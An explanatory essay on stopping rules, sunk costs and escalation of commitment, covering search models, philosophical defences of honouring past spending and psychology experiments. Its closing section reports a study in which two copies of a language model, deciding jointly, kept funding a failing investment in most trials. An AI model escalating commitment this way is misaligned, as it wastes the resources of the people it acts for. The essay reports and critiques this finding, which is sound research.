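Deadlines can make Weitzman's rule almost worthless. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-box example in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*. In one version, each box costs about 99 cents to open and has a 1% chance of containing $100. Otherwise, the first box contains $1 and the second is empty. Weitzman's rule opens the second box first because it is a fraction of a cent cheaper, which gives it a slightly higher index. But the first box is available only in the first round, so the rule loses the chance to open it. Opening the second box gains about one cent on average, while opening the first would have gained a dollar. Qin and colleagues give a different rule that always achieves at least half the best possible expected payoff.

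The rule can also fail if Pandora may take a box without opening it. Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that both the best order and the best time to stop may then change. For instance, an employer might hire a promising candidate without paying for another interview.

A more common problem in research is that projects are related, so failure in one changes the prospects of the others. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that the simple index generally no longer works in such cases. Wu studies one example, in which a solver can try several approaches to a problem of unknown difficulty. If the solver knew the difficulty, the best strategy would be to work on each approach up to a fixed limit, move on to a new one, and never go back, but without that knowledge the solver should sometimes return to an abandoned approach.

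Suppose the first two approaches have both failed. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes it more likely that the first approach was sound and needed more time. The first approach is no more likely than before to succeed in the next hour, because progress on a hard problem is slow. But a new approach now looks worse, and thinking of one takes effort. In one of Wu's examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on each of two approaches and then works on both together.

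Wu's solver may also be right never to give up. After enough failures, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed, and the solver learns nothing about how hard the problem is from working on a flawed approach. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards where it started, and a new approach becomes worth trying again. This happens as long as even a hard problem has some chance of being solved. The contractor has only one approach, so at some point it is best to stop.

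### When a breakthrough leads to more

In Keller and colleagues' bandit model, unlike in the contract, a player can keep using the risky option after a success. This makes it worth continuing for longer.

Suppose an oil company earns $1 million a year from an old field. A new site may be barren, but if it is good, it will produce a $100 million find every 20 years on average, or $5 million a year. A company that looked only at this year's expected earnings would leave the new site once the chance that it was good fell below 1/5, the same threshold as in the contract. This one-step rule ignores that a discovery would also tell the company where to drill in future. The model's formula takes this into account and, with interest at 5% a year, gives a lower threshold of 1/9.

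Keller and colleagues mainly study what happens when several players can learn from one another's results. If five such companies explore the same kind of site and cooperate, they should continue until the chance that it is good falls to 4%. If each company looks after its own interests and all follow the same strategy, they stop at 1/9 (about 11%), just as a single company would, because each would rather let the others pay for the exploration. Adding more companies therefore doesn't increase the total amount of exploration before everyone gives up.

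The model assumes that everyone knows how quickly a good option pays. A wrong assumption about this rate can change the limit a lot. Suppose the contractor's rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08 per dollar, as in the previous section's example. The limit then falls from $55 to about $50 for a $100 prize, but rises from about $106 to about $182 for a $1,000 prize.

### Put the rule in writing

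A stopping rule can end a project after a set amount of spending, on a set date, or when a specified piece of evidence appears. For the contractor, "stop when the task is no more than 20% likely to be solvable" and "stop after $55" are the same rule. The spending limit is easier to check, and a manager can enforce it without agreeing with the contractor about probabilities. A cap on an AI agent's computation works the same way.

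A deadline is a reliable substitute for a limit on the amount of work only if the work proceeds at a steady pace. While Ocean Infinity's main equipment was away from the search for Flight MH370, no evidence came in about the unsearched seabed, so the approaching deadline was no reason to think the aircraft wasn't there. Extending the agreement was consistent with a rule based on the area searched.

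The plan should also list what would justify changing the limit, such as a change in the prize or new evidence from outside the project. If the client raised the prize to $200, the limit would rise to about $72, and if the client cut it to $50, the limit would fall to about $36. Or suppose that, just as the contractor reaches the $55 limit, someone solves a very similar task, and this raises the chance that the contractor's task is solvable from 20% to 50%. That would justify spending up to another $28.

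Further failures at the expected rate don't justify raising the limit, because the original calculation already allowed for them. The contractor's 1% chance of success with the next dollar at the limit doesn't justify it either, because the rule already takes that chance into account. If the contractor wants to continue because the original estimates now look wrong, they should write down the new estimates, say what evidence supports them, and calculate a new limit before spending more.

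## Decide how much past spending should count

A contractor who reaches the $55 limit without a solution may feel that stopping would waste the $55. Textbooks advise ignoring that feeling and counting only the costs and benefits still to come. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer, who studied the feeling in 1985, summarized the rule as "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions".

Suppose someone has spent S dollars on a project, finishing it will cost another C dollars, and the finished project will be worth V dollars. Finishing gives V − C − S and stopping gives −S. The difference is V − C, which doesn't depend on S. If V is $40, C is $30 and S is $45, finishing loses $35 overall and stopping loses $45. Finishing is better, even though the project will have cost $75 in total and be worth only $40.

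The rule can therefore favour carrying on as well as stopping. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* describes someone who buys an old house to renovate and resell, just before prices fall. Some people in this position sell the house unfinished because they can no longer recover their total costs, even if finishing the renovation would lose them less money.

### What the rule assumes

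In *Sunk Costs*, Bass sets out the usual argument for the rule before criticising it. A couple have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, they feel unwell and would rather be at home. A second couple on the same road feel the same way. They paid no deposit but started with $100 less. The second couple should clearly turn back. The first couple have the same preferences, money and prospects, so they should turn back too.

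This is the same test as the second contractor in the first section, who takes over an unfinished task with all the notes. It works only if the two choosers are alike in every way that matters apart from the spending:

- They have the same evidence, including everything that the past work revealed.
- They have the same money and time left.
- They will carry out whatever plan they now think best.
- Other people will treat them in the same way, whatever they choose.
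- They value the possible outcomes in the same way, so the past adds nothing to the value of finishing.

The second condition means that past spending can matter by reducing how much money is left. Suppose a contractor with log utility has spent $40 on the $100 task, and the chance that it is solvable has fallen to 35%. With $100 left, the contractor should continue until that chance falls to about 29%. With only $40 left, the contractor should have stopped when it fell to about 40%. The rule still holds, because someone facing the same odds who had lost the same money at a casino should make the same choice.

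Doody points out that honouring sunk costs appears to violate separability, a principle that requires people to choose at any point in a decision tree as they would if the tree started there. The principle rules out little until someone specifies what counts as an outcome. According to a summary of the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, the description of the consequences must cover anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs.

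### When past spending is evidence

In the $100 contract, failure so far is a reason to stop, because it suggests that the task has no solution. Another project is certain to be finished eventually, but its total cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The prize is $40 and the expected cost is $50, so the project loses $10 on average and isn't worth starting. Planning to give up partway doesn't help, because the early dollars are the least likely to finish the project.

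If somebody has spent x dollars without success, the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 − x dollars. The expected cost of finishing is therefore (100 − x)/2 dollars, which is below $40 once x is more than $20. Somebody who has spent $30 on this project should finish it, even if spending that money was a mistake.

| Spent without success | Contract: success rate per dollar | Contract: value of carrying on | Project: success rate per dollar | Project: value of finishing |
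|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.0% | $48.91 | 1.0% | −$10 |
| $20 | 3.0% | $25.19 | 1.3% | $0 |
| $40 | 1.8% | $5.10 | 1.7% | $10 |
| $60 | 0.8% | Stop | 2.5% | $20 |

Spending $60 on failed work is a good reason to abandon the contract, because each failure lowers the success rate per dollar. It is also a good reason to finish the project, where the amount of work is limited and each failure uses up some of it, so the rate rises.

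*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that responding to sunk costs is often rational, partly because they carry this kind of information. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which the size of a past investment is irrelevant only if the success rate is exactly constant. A contractor who was certain that the $100 task was solvable would face a constant rate.

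But this argument doesn't conflict with the textbook rule. A second contractor with the same notes should make the same choice in both cases, because the evidence comes from the work, not the price. If $10 of the first $30 spent on the project went on a wasted train fare, only $20 of work has been done, so the project is back at the break-even point.

The case for finishing also depends on knowing that the project will take no more than $100 of work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no amount of work will finish it, and that otherwise the total needed is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, as before. The project is then worth continuing only after more than $70 of failed work, instead of $20. After $60, continuing would lose about $3 on average instead of gaining $20.

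People often underestimate this risk on projects that keep growing. *Visions and Mirages* describes a project in which each completed step reveals another. At every stage, the estimated remaining cost is small enough to justify finishing, so anyone following the textbook rule continues, and the project never ends. The problem is the estimate. If a manager has said "only $20 more" five times and been wrong each time, the sixth estimate should be much higher, or much less certain. Past spending is useful here because it shows how bad the forecasts have been.

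McAfee and colleagues also discuss limits on money and time. A researcher two years from retirement may not have enough time left to make learning a new field worthwhile, so staying with the current project may be best. A firm that has spent most of its money may be able to finish its current project but not start another. In both cases, the reason to continue is the limited time or money that remains.

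Their earlier version adds that a large loss may show that a project's returns vary more than its owner thought, and that wider variation can make the project more valuable to an owner who is free to close it. But a loss also tends to lower the expected return, so losses are not generally encouraging.

### Spending as a record of a forgotten forecast

People often remember what they spent on a project better than why they started it. A developer halfway through an apartment block has receipts for the building costs but may only vaguely remember the market research. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, show that such a person should use the spending to infer the original forecast.

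In one model, an investor first learns the value X of a finished project and the cost c₁ of starting it. If the investor starts, a second cost c₂ appears, and the investor either pays it and receives X or abandons the project. An investor with perfect memory should follow the textbook rule, which is to finish whenever c₂ is at most X, regardless of c₁.

Now suppose that the investor remembers c₁ but forgets X. The best remaining estimate of X is the average value of the projects that the investor would have started at that cost. The investor should finish if

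c₂ ≤ E[X | started at cost c₁].

A higher starting cost makes an investor more selective, so a high starting cost suggests that the forecast was good. For example, suppose X and c₂ are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100.

| Cost of starting | Starts projects worth at least | Later finishes if the cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $51 | $75 |
| $20 | $66 | $83 |

For a project that is really worth $70, an investor with good records would pay up to $70 to finish, whatever it cost to start. The forgetful investor would pay up to $75 if starting had cost $10 and up to $83 if it had cost $20. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that France and Britain kept funding after learning that it would be unprofitable. The forgetful investor is making the best use of a poor memory, but still loses money whenever the cost of finishing is between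 $70 and the higher limit.

A high past cost can also be a bad sign. If an oil company finds drilling unexpectedly expensive, extraction may be expensive too, so an investor who has forgotten the details should be less willing to finish. In Baliga and Ely's experiment, people who could see the project's value were less likely to finish after a high starting cost, while those who had to remember the value were more likely to.

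Organisations also lose information, especially when managers leave. Baliga and Ely discuss Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued his predecessor's restructuring plan. They suggest the plan contained information the company had otherwise lost. A new manager who doesn't know why a project exists has some reason to assume that the people who paid for it knew something. That reason disappears if the original forecast is on file, because the new manager can check it against what has happened since.

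### Using sunk costs against temptation

A person may also know what is best and expect not to do it. Suppose a gym visit brings discomfort equivalent to losing $10 today and health benefits worth $15 later. The visit is worthwhile, but someone who counts every later benefit at half its value will compare $10 with $7.50 and stay at home. Economists call this present bias. If the same person has bought a membership and avoiding wasting it is worth $3 to them, they will go, because the visit is now worth $10.50 to them.

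Robert Nozick made an argument of this kind in 1993, which the Prindle Institute (2022) illustrates with a concert. Someone who wants to go on Saturday but fears they will feel too lazy that day can buy a ticket on Friday. If they tend to honour sunk costs, the ticket makes them more likely to go. It may also convince a doubtful friend that they will be there.

Hong, Huang and Zhao propose a different mechanism in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*. A person's present self may incur a cost to signal to their future self that the project has a high chance of success. The signal encourages the future self to keep working, so a higher sunk cost makes continuing more likely. The results of their laboratory experiment were consistent with this. In *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency*, Jain and Chen (2023) found experimentally that sunk costs could make people better off by getting them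 to work harder.

The device has to be about the right strength. If the gym member's dislike of waste counted for $6 instead of $3, they would also make visits that bring $10 worth of discomfort and only $9 worth of benefits.

Nozick's argument also supports less than it first appears to. It gives a good reason on Friday to buy the ticket, and perhaps a reason to be the kind of person who uses tickets. It doesn't show that the $50 paid on Friday is itself a reason to go on Saturday. Suppose the concertgoer wakes up with a fever. The ticket was meant to overcome laziness, and going to the concert ill would be a side effect. A better device, if one were available, would overcome laziness without also pushing a sick person to go.

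### Reputation

Stopping a project may reveal that starting it was a mistake. Baliga and Ely summarise a 1989 model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut in which an agent loses reputation by reversing course on an investment, and so has a reason to continue.

Suppose that finishing a project would cost a firm another $50 and bring in only $20 on average, so stopping would save the firm $30. The manager who chose the project expects to lose $15 in future pay by admitting that it has failed, and bears none of the cost of finishing it. Carrying on may therefore be rational for the manager, even though it is worse for the firm.

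If the firm knew the figures, it could offer the manager $20 to stop, and both would be better off. But the manager often knows more than the firm about the project's prospects, so the firm may not realise there is a problem. It can learn something by asking whether a manager with the same information but no connection to the original decision would finish the project.

Reputation can also benefit the organisation. A contractor known for finishing difficult jobs may win more work, which the textbook rule counts as a future benefit. A reputation for honouring sunk costs might even deter rivals. Brian Weatherson's *Sunk Costs* (2004) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win. Weatherson finds this unconvincing as a general defence, because a small change in circumstances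 can make the same move a very bad one.

### Redeeming past sacrifices

The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a more ambitious claim in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). If other people have made large sacrifices for a valuable goal, one might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, he writes in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004). Reaching the goal would mean that the sacrifices contributed to something, even though nothing done now can undo them.

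Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, defends a similar view, using an observation by the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618 nobody could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on how long the fighting would last. Later events made the fighting of 1618 the start of a thirty-year war, though they had no causal effect on it. Kauppinen thinks the value of a person's past efforts can depend on later events in the same way.

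Kauppinen gives the example of a lawyer who has recovered from addiction and must choose between two equally worthwhile jobs, one of which involves helping young people with addictions. That job would turn the lawyer's bad years into a source of useful understanding, which seems a good reason to choose it. The reason would remain even if the lawyer expected to be just as happy in the other job.

Kauppinen still treats a past investment as a sunk cost if nothing the person can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. Someone who has paid $120 for a concert and then receives a free ticket to a better one on the same night should go to the better one, because using the first ticket wouldn't make it a better purchase.

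Orthodox decision theory cannot explain why counting past spending is irrational. It requires only that preferences be coherent, and a person can coherently prefer using a ticket for a worse concert to wasting it and attending a better one. To call this preference irrational, defenders of the textbook rule of ignoring past spending need a view about which preferences people have good reason to hold, as well as the mathematics of expected value.

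Bass raises a related difficulty about promises. Two people have the same preferences, money and prospects, but one has promised to collect a neighbour's mail. The argument about the two couples implies that the promise should make no difference to what they do. Most people think it should, even if the promise was made to a dying person and nobody else knows about it. We could reply that the person who promised would lose something by breaking the promise, because they would no longer be a promise-keeper. But someone who honours sunk costs could say the same about being the kind of person who honours them. Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, although he thinks people should often ignore sunk costs.

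Weatherson objects to Kelly's defence by asking which past acts deserve redemption. In 2002 the Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark, whose salary was $5 million, long after it was clear that he was hitting badly, and giving him more games did not redeem that spending. Doody argues that Kelly's account fits people committed to a goal from the start better than people making a bet. For example, someone who buys an opera ticket only to have the option of going hasn't sacrificed anything for the sake of going.

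Trying to redeem a sacrifice can also create more sacrifices. If a war now looks unwinnable, continuing it for the sake of the dead will probably kill more people without redeeming any of the deaths. The preference Kelly describes counts as a reason to continue only in proportion to the chance of success.

Past spending can justify only a limited amount of further spending. Suppose the contractor on the $100 task cares so much about past effort that each dollar already spent adds a dollar to the value of success. After $50 of work, success would be worth $150. Even this extreme preference raises the spending limit only from about $55 to about $68, because the chance that the task is solvable keeps falling.

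A harder case arises when the sunk costs are harms to other people. *Moral Sunk Costs* considers someone who believed at the outset that a worthy goal justified harm up to a certain limit. They have since caused harm without making progress. They could still achieve the goal with further harm that is within the original limit, but the total would exceed it. The textbook rule compares the goal only with the further harm, so it permits going on. But if the limit was meant to apply to all the harm done for the goal, going on would break it. Which view is right depends on what justified the limit.

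### The story that a choice tells

Doody's own defence starts from the observation that people feel pressure from sunk costs in some cases but not others. Someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket may feel pressure to go even if they would rather stay at home, but someone who rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it in the sunshine. Both have paid for something they don't want to use.

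According to Doody, the choices differ in what they reveal. Staying at home makes it obvious that buying the ticket turned out badly. Going to the opera looks as if the person wanted to go all along, since nobody else can see how they feel. Wearing the raincoat hides nothing, because everyone can see that it isn't raining. Doody calls what people want to hide "diachronic misfortune". A person suffers it when they end up with an outcome that is worse, by their own standards, than one they could have reached by choosing differently earlier.

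In *Rationalising the Past*, the economist Erik Eyster develops the related idea that people may choose something now to make a past choice look right. Doody goes further and argues that it is reasonable to want to hide misfortune. People depend on others who want reliable and successful partners, so over time they have come to care about telling flattering stories about themselves. They now care about this for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet food whether or not they need the calories.

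The desire for a flattering story may be a good explanation of why people honour sunk costs. The evidence Doody cites is suggestive, though he notes that other theories could account for it. The desire is weaker as a justification, because Doody allows that other considerations can outweigh it. They usually will in business, where looking consistent could mean spending $30,000 of a client's money rather than an evening at the opera.

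Doody's definition also suggests a remedy. A person can make the right choice at every step and still suffer diachronic misfortune through bad luck. The contractor who stops at $55 was right to start, even though never starting would have turned out better. An audience that can see the original estimates and the stopping rule has no reason to think less of the contractor, who therefore has little to hide.

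### When neither option is clearly better

*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't rely on other people's opinions. It rejects the usual assumption that people can rank every pair of options. For example, a graduate choosing between law and music may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If the two were exactly tied, an extra $100 a year in one career would settle the choice, but the graduate would probably be just as undecided.

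Someone with incomplete preferences still has to act, and choosing afresh each time can be expensive. Suppose the contractor can't rank two methods and picks one at random every morning, and each change of method costs $5. Over eight days, the contractor will switch 3.5 times on average, wasting an average of $17.50. Staying with the first method unless a clearly better one appears would avoid this waste. Sher and colleagues argue that such conservative policies are a sensible way to act on incomplete preferences and help explain the sunk-cost effect.

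IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) applies the argument to management. It contrasts Concorde with the Lisa, a $10,000 computer that Apple launched in 1983. The Lisa failed commercially, but its windows, icons and mouse-based navigation reappeared in the Macintosh a year later. This example only weakly supports honoring sunk costs. If Apple's managers could foresee that the work would be useful in another computer, the textbook rule would have counted that as a future benefit. If they couldn't, the later success was partly luck.

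The argument from incomplete preferences is sound, but it supports persistence only when neither option is clearly better. The reason it offers for persisting is the earlier choice, not the amount spent. A contractor with no clear preference between two methods would have as much reason to stay with one after spending $5 on it as after spending $50, unless the work had changed the prospects.

### An agent with full records and no reputation

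Some of these arguments still apply to an agent that remembers everything and doesn't need to impress anyone. Its past work is still evidence, and its remaining money and time still limit what it can do next. Applying the textbook rule correctly means considering both.

Baliga and Ely's argument no longer applies if the records contain the forecast and the reasons for it. A firm or program that resumes a project with only a list of its expenses, even a complete one, is in the same position as the forgetful investor and should treat the spending as a clue to the missing forecast.

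Even an agent with full records may be tempted to abandon good plans. If it predicts that it will, it may still benefit from a commitment device, but an agent that reliably follows its plans doesn't need one. Reputational arguments, including most of Doody's, don't apply when there is no audience. They do apply if the agent acts for a person or firm with a reputation, and the agent should then count any future harm or benefit to that reputation.

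Kelly's argument depends on what the agent values, so neither records nor anonymity affects it. If a client wants past sacrifices to count, the agent should ask how much that is worth and add it to the prize before calculating when to stop. The argument from incomplete preferences also still holds, because even an agent with a perfect memory may be unable to tell which of two projects is better. It is then reasonable for the agent to continue with the one it has started.

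## Recognise escalation of commitment

Suppose the contractor reaches the $55 limit without a solution and says that another $20 of work might produce one. It might, but the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to 20%, so the extra work would produce a solution only about 13% of the time. On average, it would cost about $18.50, even if the contractor stopped as soon as a solution appeared, and bring in about $12.60.

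If 100 contractors in this position carried on, about 13 would succeed, and each of them could cite the result as proof that persistence works. But together the 100 would have spent about $1,850 to win less than $1,300.

The amount spent also doesn't show whether the contractor should have stopped. If the task had an 80% chance of being solvable at the start, a contractor who has spent $70 without success should already have stopped, because the next dollar adds only 54 cents to the expected prize. If the chance was 95%, the next dollar still adds $1.82, and the limit is about $87. An onlooker who sees only the spending can't tell which case applies, and the contractor may not be able to either. A little optimism is enough to justify going on. With a starting chance of 80%, the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to 11% after $70, and the contractor needs to believe only that it is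 20%.

A better test is to ask a reviewer who did not start the project, like the second contractor in the first section, what return to expect from the next dollar. If the reviewer expects less than $1 and the first contractor still wants to continue, continuing is escalation unless the first contractor can name evidence or a future benefit that the reviewer has missed.

In a single case, the reviewer may be wrong, perhaps because they know less about the work. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving many people the same prospects and varying only the history.

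### Responsibility for a failing investment

In the classic experiment, in 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company with falling profits. Some first gave $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first.

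When the chosen division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it $13.07 million on average, compared with $9.43 million from students who had inherited the choice. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing investment to justify having made it.

The students didn't know how much good the new money would do. Research money might help a struggling division most, so $13.07 million isn't obviously too much. This uncertainty can't explain the gap between the groups, because both saw the same results. But students who chose a division presumably liked its prospects, whereas many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other division. In 2009, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Birgit Thurow-Kröning and Dieter Frey found that such differences in preference could account for the effect of responsibility. People who keep funding a division because they still think it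 is the better one may be mistaken, but they aren't necessarily trying to justify their original choice.

Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. According to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, Białek and colleagues found in 2021 that 365 participants did not escalate but invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 study of what happens when responsibility changes hands had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which fixed its methods in advance, found partial support for Staw. Responsibility may well matter, but probably less reliably than the original experiment suggests.

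### Money spent and work nearly finished

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known scenario, from 1985, an aircraft company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people asked whether to spend the last $1 million on finishing the project, 41 said yes. Another 60 people read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had suggested using $1 million to develop such a plane, with the same competitor in the market. Only 10 of them said yes.

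The two versions differ in how much work remains as well as in past spending, so the huge difference in responses may not be due to past spending alone. In the first version, $1 million buys a finished plane, while in the second it's less clear what $1 million will achieve. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two factors by independently varying the money spent and the share of the work completed. People were more willing to continue when more of the work was done, while the amount spent made little difference.

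Being close to completion can be a good reason to continue, as it was for the $40 project in the previous section, where success required only finishing the work. It is a weaker reason for the plane, because spending the last $1 million makes the company more likely to finish the plane but does little to make anyone buy it. When a manager says that a project is nearly there, the work may be almost done even though the payoff is unlikely, so the reviewer should ask how likely the payoff is.

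Arkes and Blumer found that people gave a project a better chance of success if they had already put money into it. In 2000, Arkes and Laura Hutzel tested whether this optimism is why people persist. They told half their participants exactly how likely the project was to succeed, which left little room for wishful thinking. Past investment still made these participants more willing to continue, so inflated estimates can't be the whole explanation.

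In their second experiment, participants who estimated the chance of success after deciding whether to invest gave higher estimates than those who estimated it beforehand. Apparently, people decided first and then chose estimates that fit the decision. Writing down the chance of success before discussing whether to continue therefore seems an easy precaution.

### How large the effect is

Participants have no money at stake in hypothetical scenarios, so Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real tickets. They sold season tickets at a university theatre to 60 people, each randomly assigned a price of $15, $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 attended 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount.

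In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski point out that a higher price may have made the plays seem better. Their own experiment, with 1,806 people online, avoids this problem. Participants bought a ticket for a paid counting task and only then learned whether it had cost them $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. They knew the possible prices in advance, so they could not infer anything about the task from the price they paid. Paying $2 more led them to work 1.1 minutes longer, on a task that took 13.8 minutes on average. The effect is 0.09 standard deviations, which most earlier studies were too small to detect. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

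The same researchers also used a browser extension to vary how soon viewers could skip the advertisement before a YouTube video. Across 11,328 videos, a longer wait had no overall effect on how long people watched. The share of people who left before the video started was 5.2 percentage points higher with a ten-second wait than when they could skip at once. Any wish to make the wait worthwhile was too weak to offset the annoyance of waiting.

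Earlier field trials in which people paid different prices for water purifier, mosquito nets or tutorials also found that the price had no effect on how much people used them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest this may be because those trials varied only the size of a discount, and someone who pays less than the normal price may feel no loss to recover. Their own online data didn't clearly show that losses matter more than discounts, but the overall effect was so small that the comparison is weak.

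Other experiments find much larger effects. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online chose whether to work on imaginary projects with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying $1. Working meant solving a demanding sum. Some projects turned out to need a second sum, and participants then saw new odds and could give up. Participants knew that getting a sum right didn't change the odds, so they had no reason to think that trying harder would rescue a project.

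The fitted results imply that a typical person in the laboratory would accept a project with a 50% chance of success 75% of the time if they had done no work on it, and 93% of the time if they had already solved an easier sum for it. Online, the figures were 62% and 93%. A harder first sum made people more willing to continue only if the second sum was also hard.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. Participants faced the second decision only if they had agreed to do the first sum, so these decisions came disproportionately from moments when they felt like working. Those who had accepted a hard first sum were also more likely to be in the mood for another. The analysis accounts for some people being keener than others, but not for changes in one person's mood. Bogdanov and colleagues add that people had spent time as well as effort, and that solving one hard sum may have made them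 more confident about the next.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two kinds of decision. A theatregoer with a season ticket can skip one performance and still use the ticket for the rest of the season, while someone halfway through a project gets nothing unless they continue. Stefan Roth, Thomas Robbert and Lennart Straus used this distinction in a 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 98 effect sizes, and found sunk-cost effects in both kinds of decision. An earlier meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) linked escalation to both sunk costs and personal responsibility. Many of the studies behind these meta-analyses used small samples or invented cases, and the combined results share those weaknesses.

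Other people's opinions may explain some of the variation. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, reports three preregistered studies in which people persisted to protect their reputation and relationships, and did so less when they had no audience or obligation. In further studies, voters rewarded decision-makers who stayed committed. A dislike of waste may also contribute. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies from 1996 in which people gave up some benefit to avoid being wasteful, and reproduced the results of two of them.

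### The dollar auction

Escalation can also happen when nobody cares about past spending. In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder wins the dollar, but the top two bidders both pay their bids. Shubik reported that the bidders often paid between three and five dollars in total.

Suppose the prize is $100 and each bid must be $5 above the last. A bidder who is behind can either quit and lose their bid or raise it by $10 to take the lead.

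| Trailing bid | Leading bid | Trailing bidder's result after quitting | Result after raising, if the rival quits | Total of the two bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $50 | −$45 | $45 | $95 |
| $50 | $55 | −$50 | $40 | $105 |
| $95 | $100 | −$95 | −$5 | $195 |
| $145 | $150 | −$145 | −$55 | $295 |

At every stage, raising leaves the bidder $90 better off than quitting if the rival then gives up, and $10 worse off if the rival raises again and the bidder then quits. Raising is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will give up. The bidder's earlier bids don't affect this calculation, so a newcomer who took over the bidder's position would make the same choice. Both bidders can ignore sunk costs, as textbooks advise, and still together pay more than the prize is worth.

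Suppose the bidding opens at $5 and each bidder then has a 10% chance of giving up at every turn. Neither can improve their average result by quitting earlier or later. Together they pay $95 on average, but more than $100 in about 35% of auctions.

A bidder can do better by learning from the rival's behaviour. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival is stubborn and will never quit, and that a rival who isn't stubborn has a 20% chance of giving up at each turn. Before the first raise, the chance that the rival will give up next is 16%. Each raise that the rival answers makes stubbornness more likely, and after seven of them the chance has fallen to 9%. A bidder who starts second should therefore raise at most seven times, to $70. It is a mistake to assume that the rival is no more likely to be stubborn after the tenth raise than after the first.

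Bidders can avoid a contest if they know each other's budgets. Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that if each bidder has exactly $250, and both know it, the first should open with $60 and the second should not bid.

Companies that race to develop the same product face a similar problem, since the loser can't recover its research costs. Asking whether the next dollar is worth spending is still the right test at each step, but it requires an honest estimate of how the rival will respond. A company also needs to apply the test before its opening bid, when staying out costs nothing.

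### A language model in Staw's experiment

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first 2,000, which copied Staw's experiment, the model played the financial executive. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that went to the division chosen in the first round.

| First choice and result | Staw's students | o4-mini |
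|---|---|---|
| Own choice, did badly | $13.07 million | $4.65 million |
| Predecessor's choice, did badly | $9.43 million | $5.18 million |
| Own choice, did well | $9.18 million | $14.41 million |
| Predecessor's choice, did well | $8.35 million | $14.19 million |

The model showed no escalation. It moved money away from a division that had done badly, and did so slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. This doesn't show that its allocations were good. Giving most of the money to the division with better recent results is a simple rule that ignores how much difference the new money would make. The case contains too little information to calculate that difference.

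In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had already decided how to invest. It supported none of the 500 plans to put more money into a division that had done badly. But it also supported only 5.6% of plans to reinvest in a division that had done well, which is hard to reconcile with its choices in the first study.

The results changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided jointly as peers, compared with 46.2% of 249 trials when one was in charge and the other only advised. If this result holds up, asking a second copy of a model to agree on a decision could make escalation more likely.

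Those figures may be unreliable because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It gives the average share of money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, identical to the escalation rates, but gives the overall average as 0.487. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be much higher. At least one column must be wrong, so it's hard to know how much money the agents put into the failing division. The study also reports no escalation rate for a single agent facing the same decision, which we would need to measure the effect of discussion.

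In the last 2,000 trials, the model played an executive who had championed a division for over 20 years. The division was failing, but the executive's stock options depended on it. The executive was also facing a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and might lose their job. The model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in almost every trial.

The prompt gives the executive stock options in one division, and so a financial reason to favour it even if the company would do better to fund the other. The study doesn't test the same failing division without the personal pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered, or whether past investment did. The trials also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The median allocation equals the lower quartile, and the upper quartile equals the maximum, so the model must have repeated a few answers.

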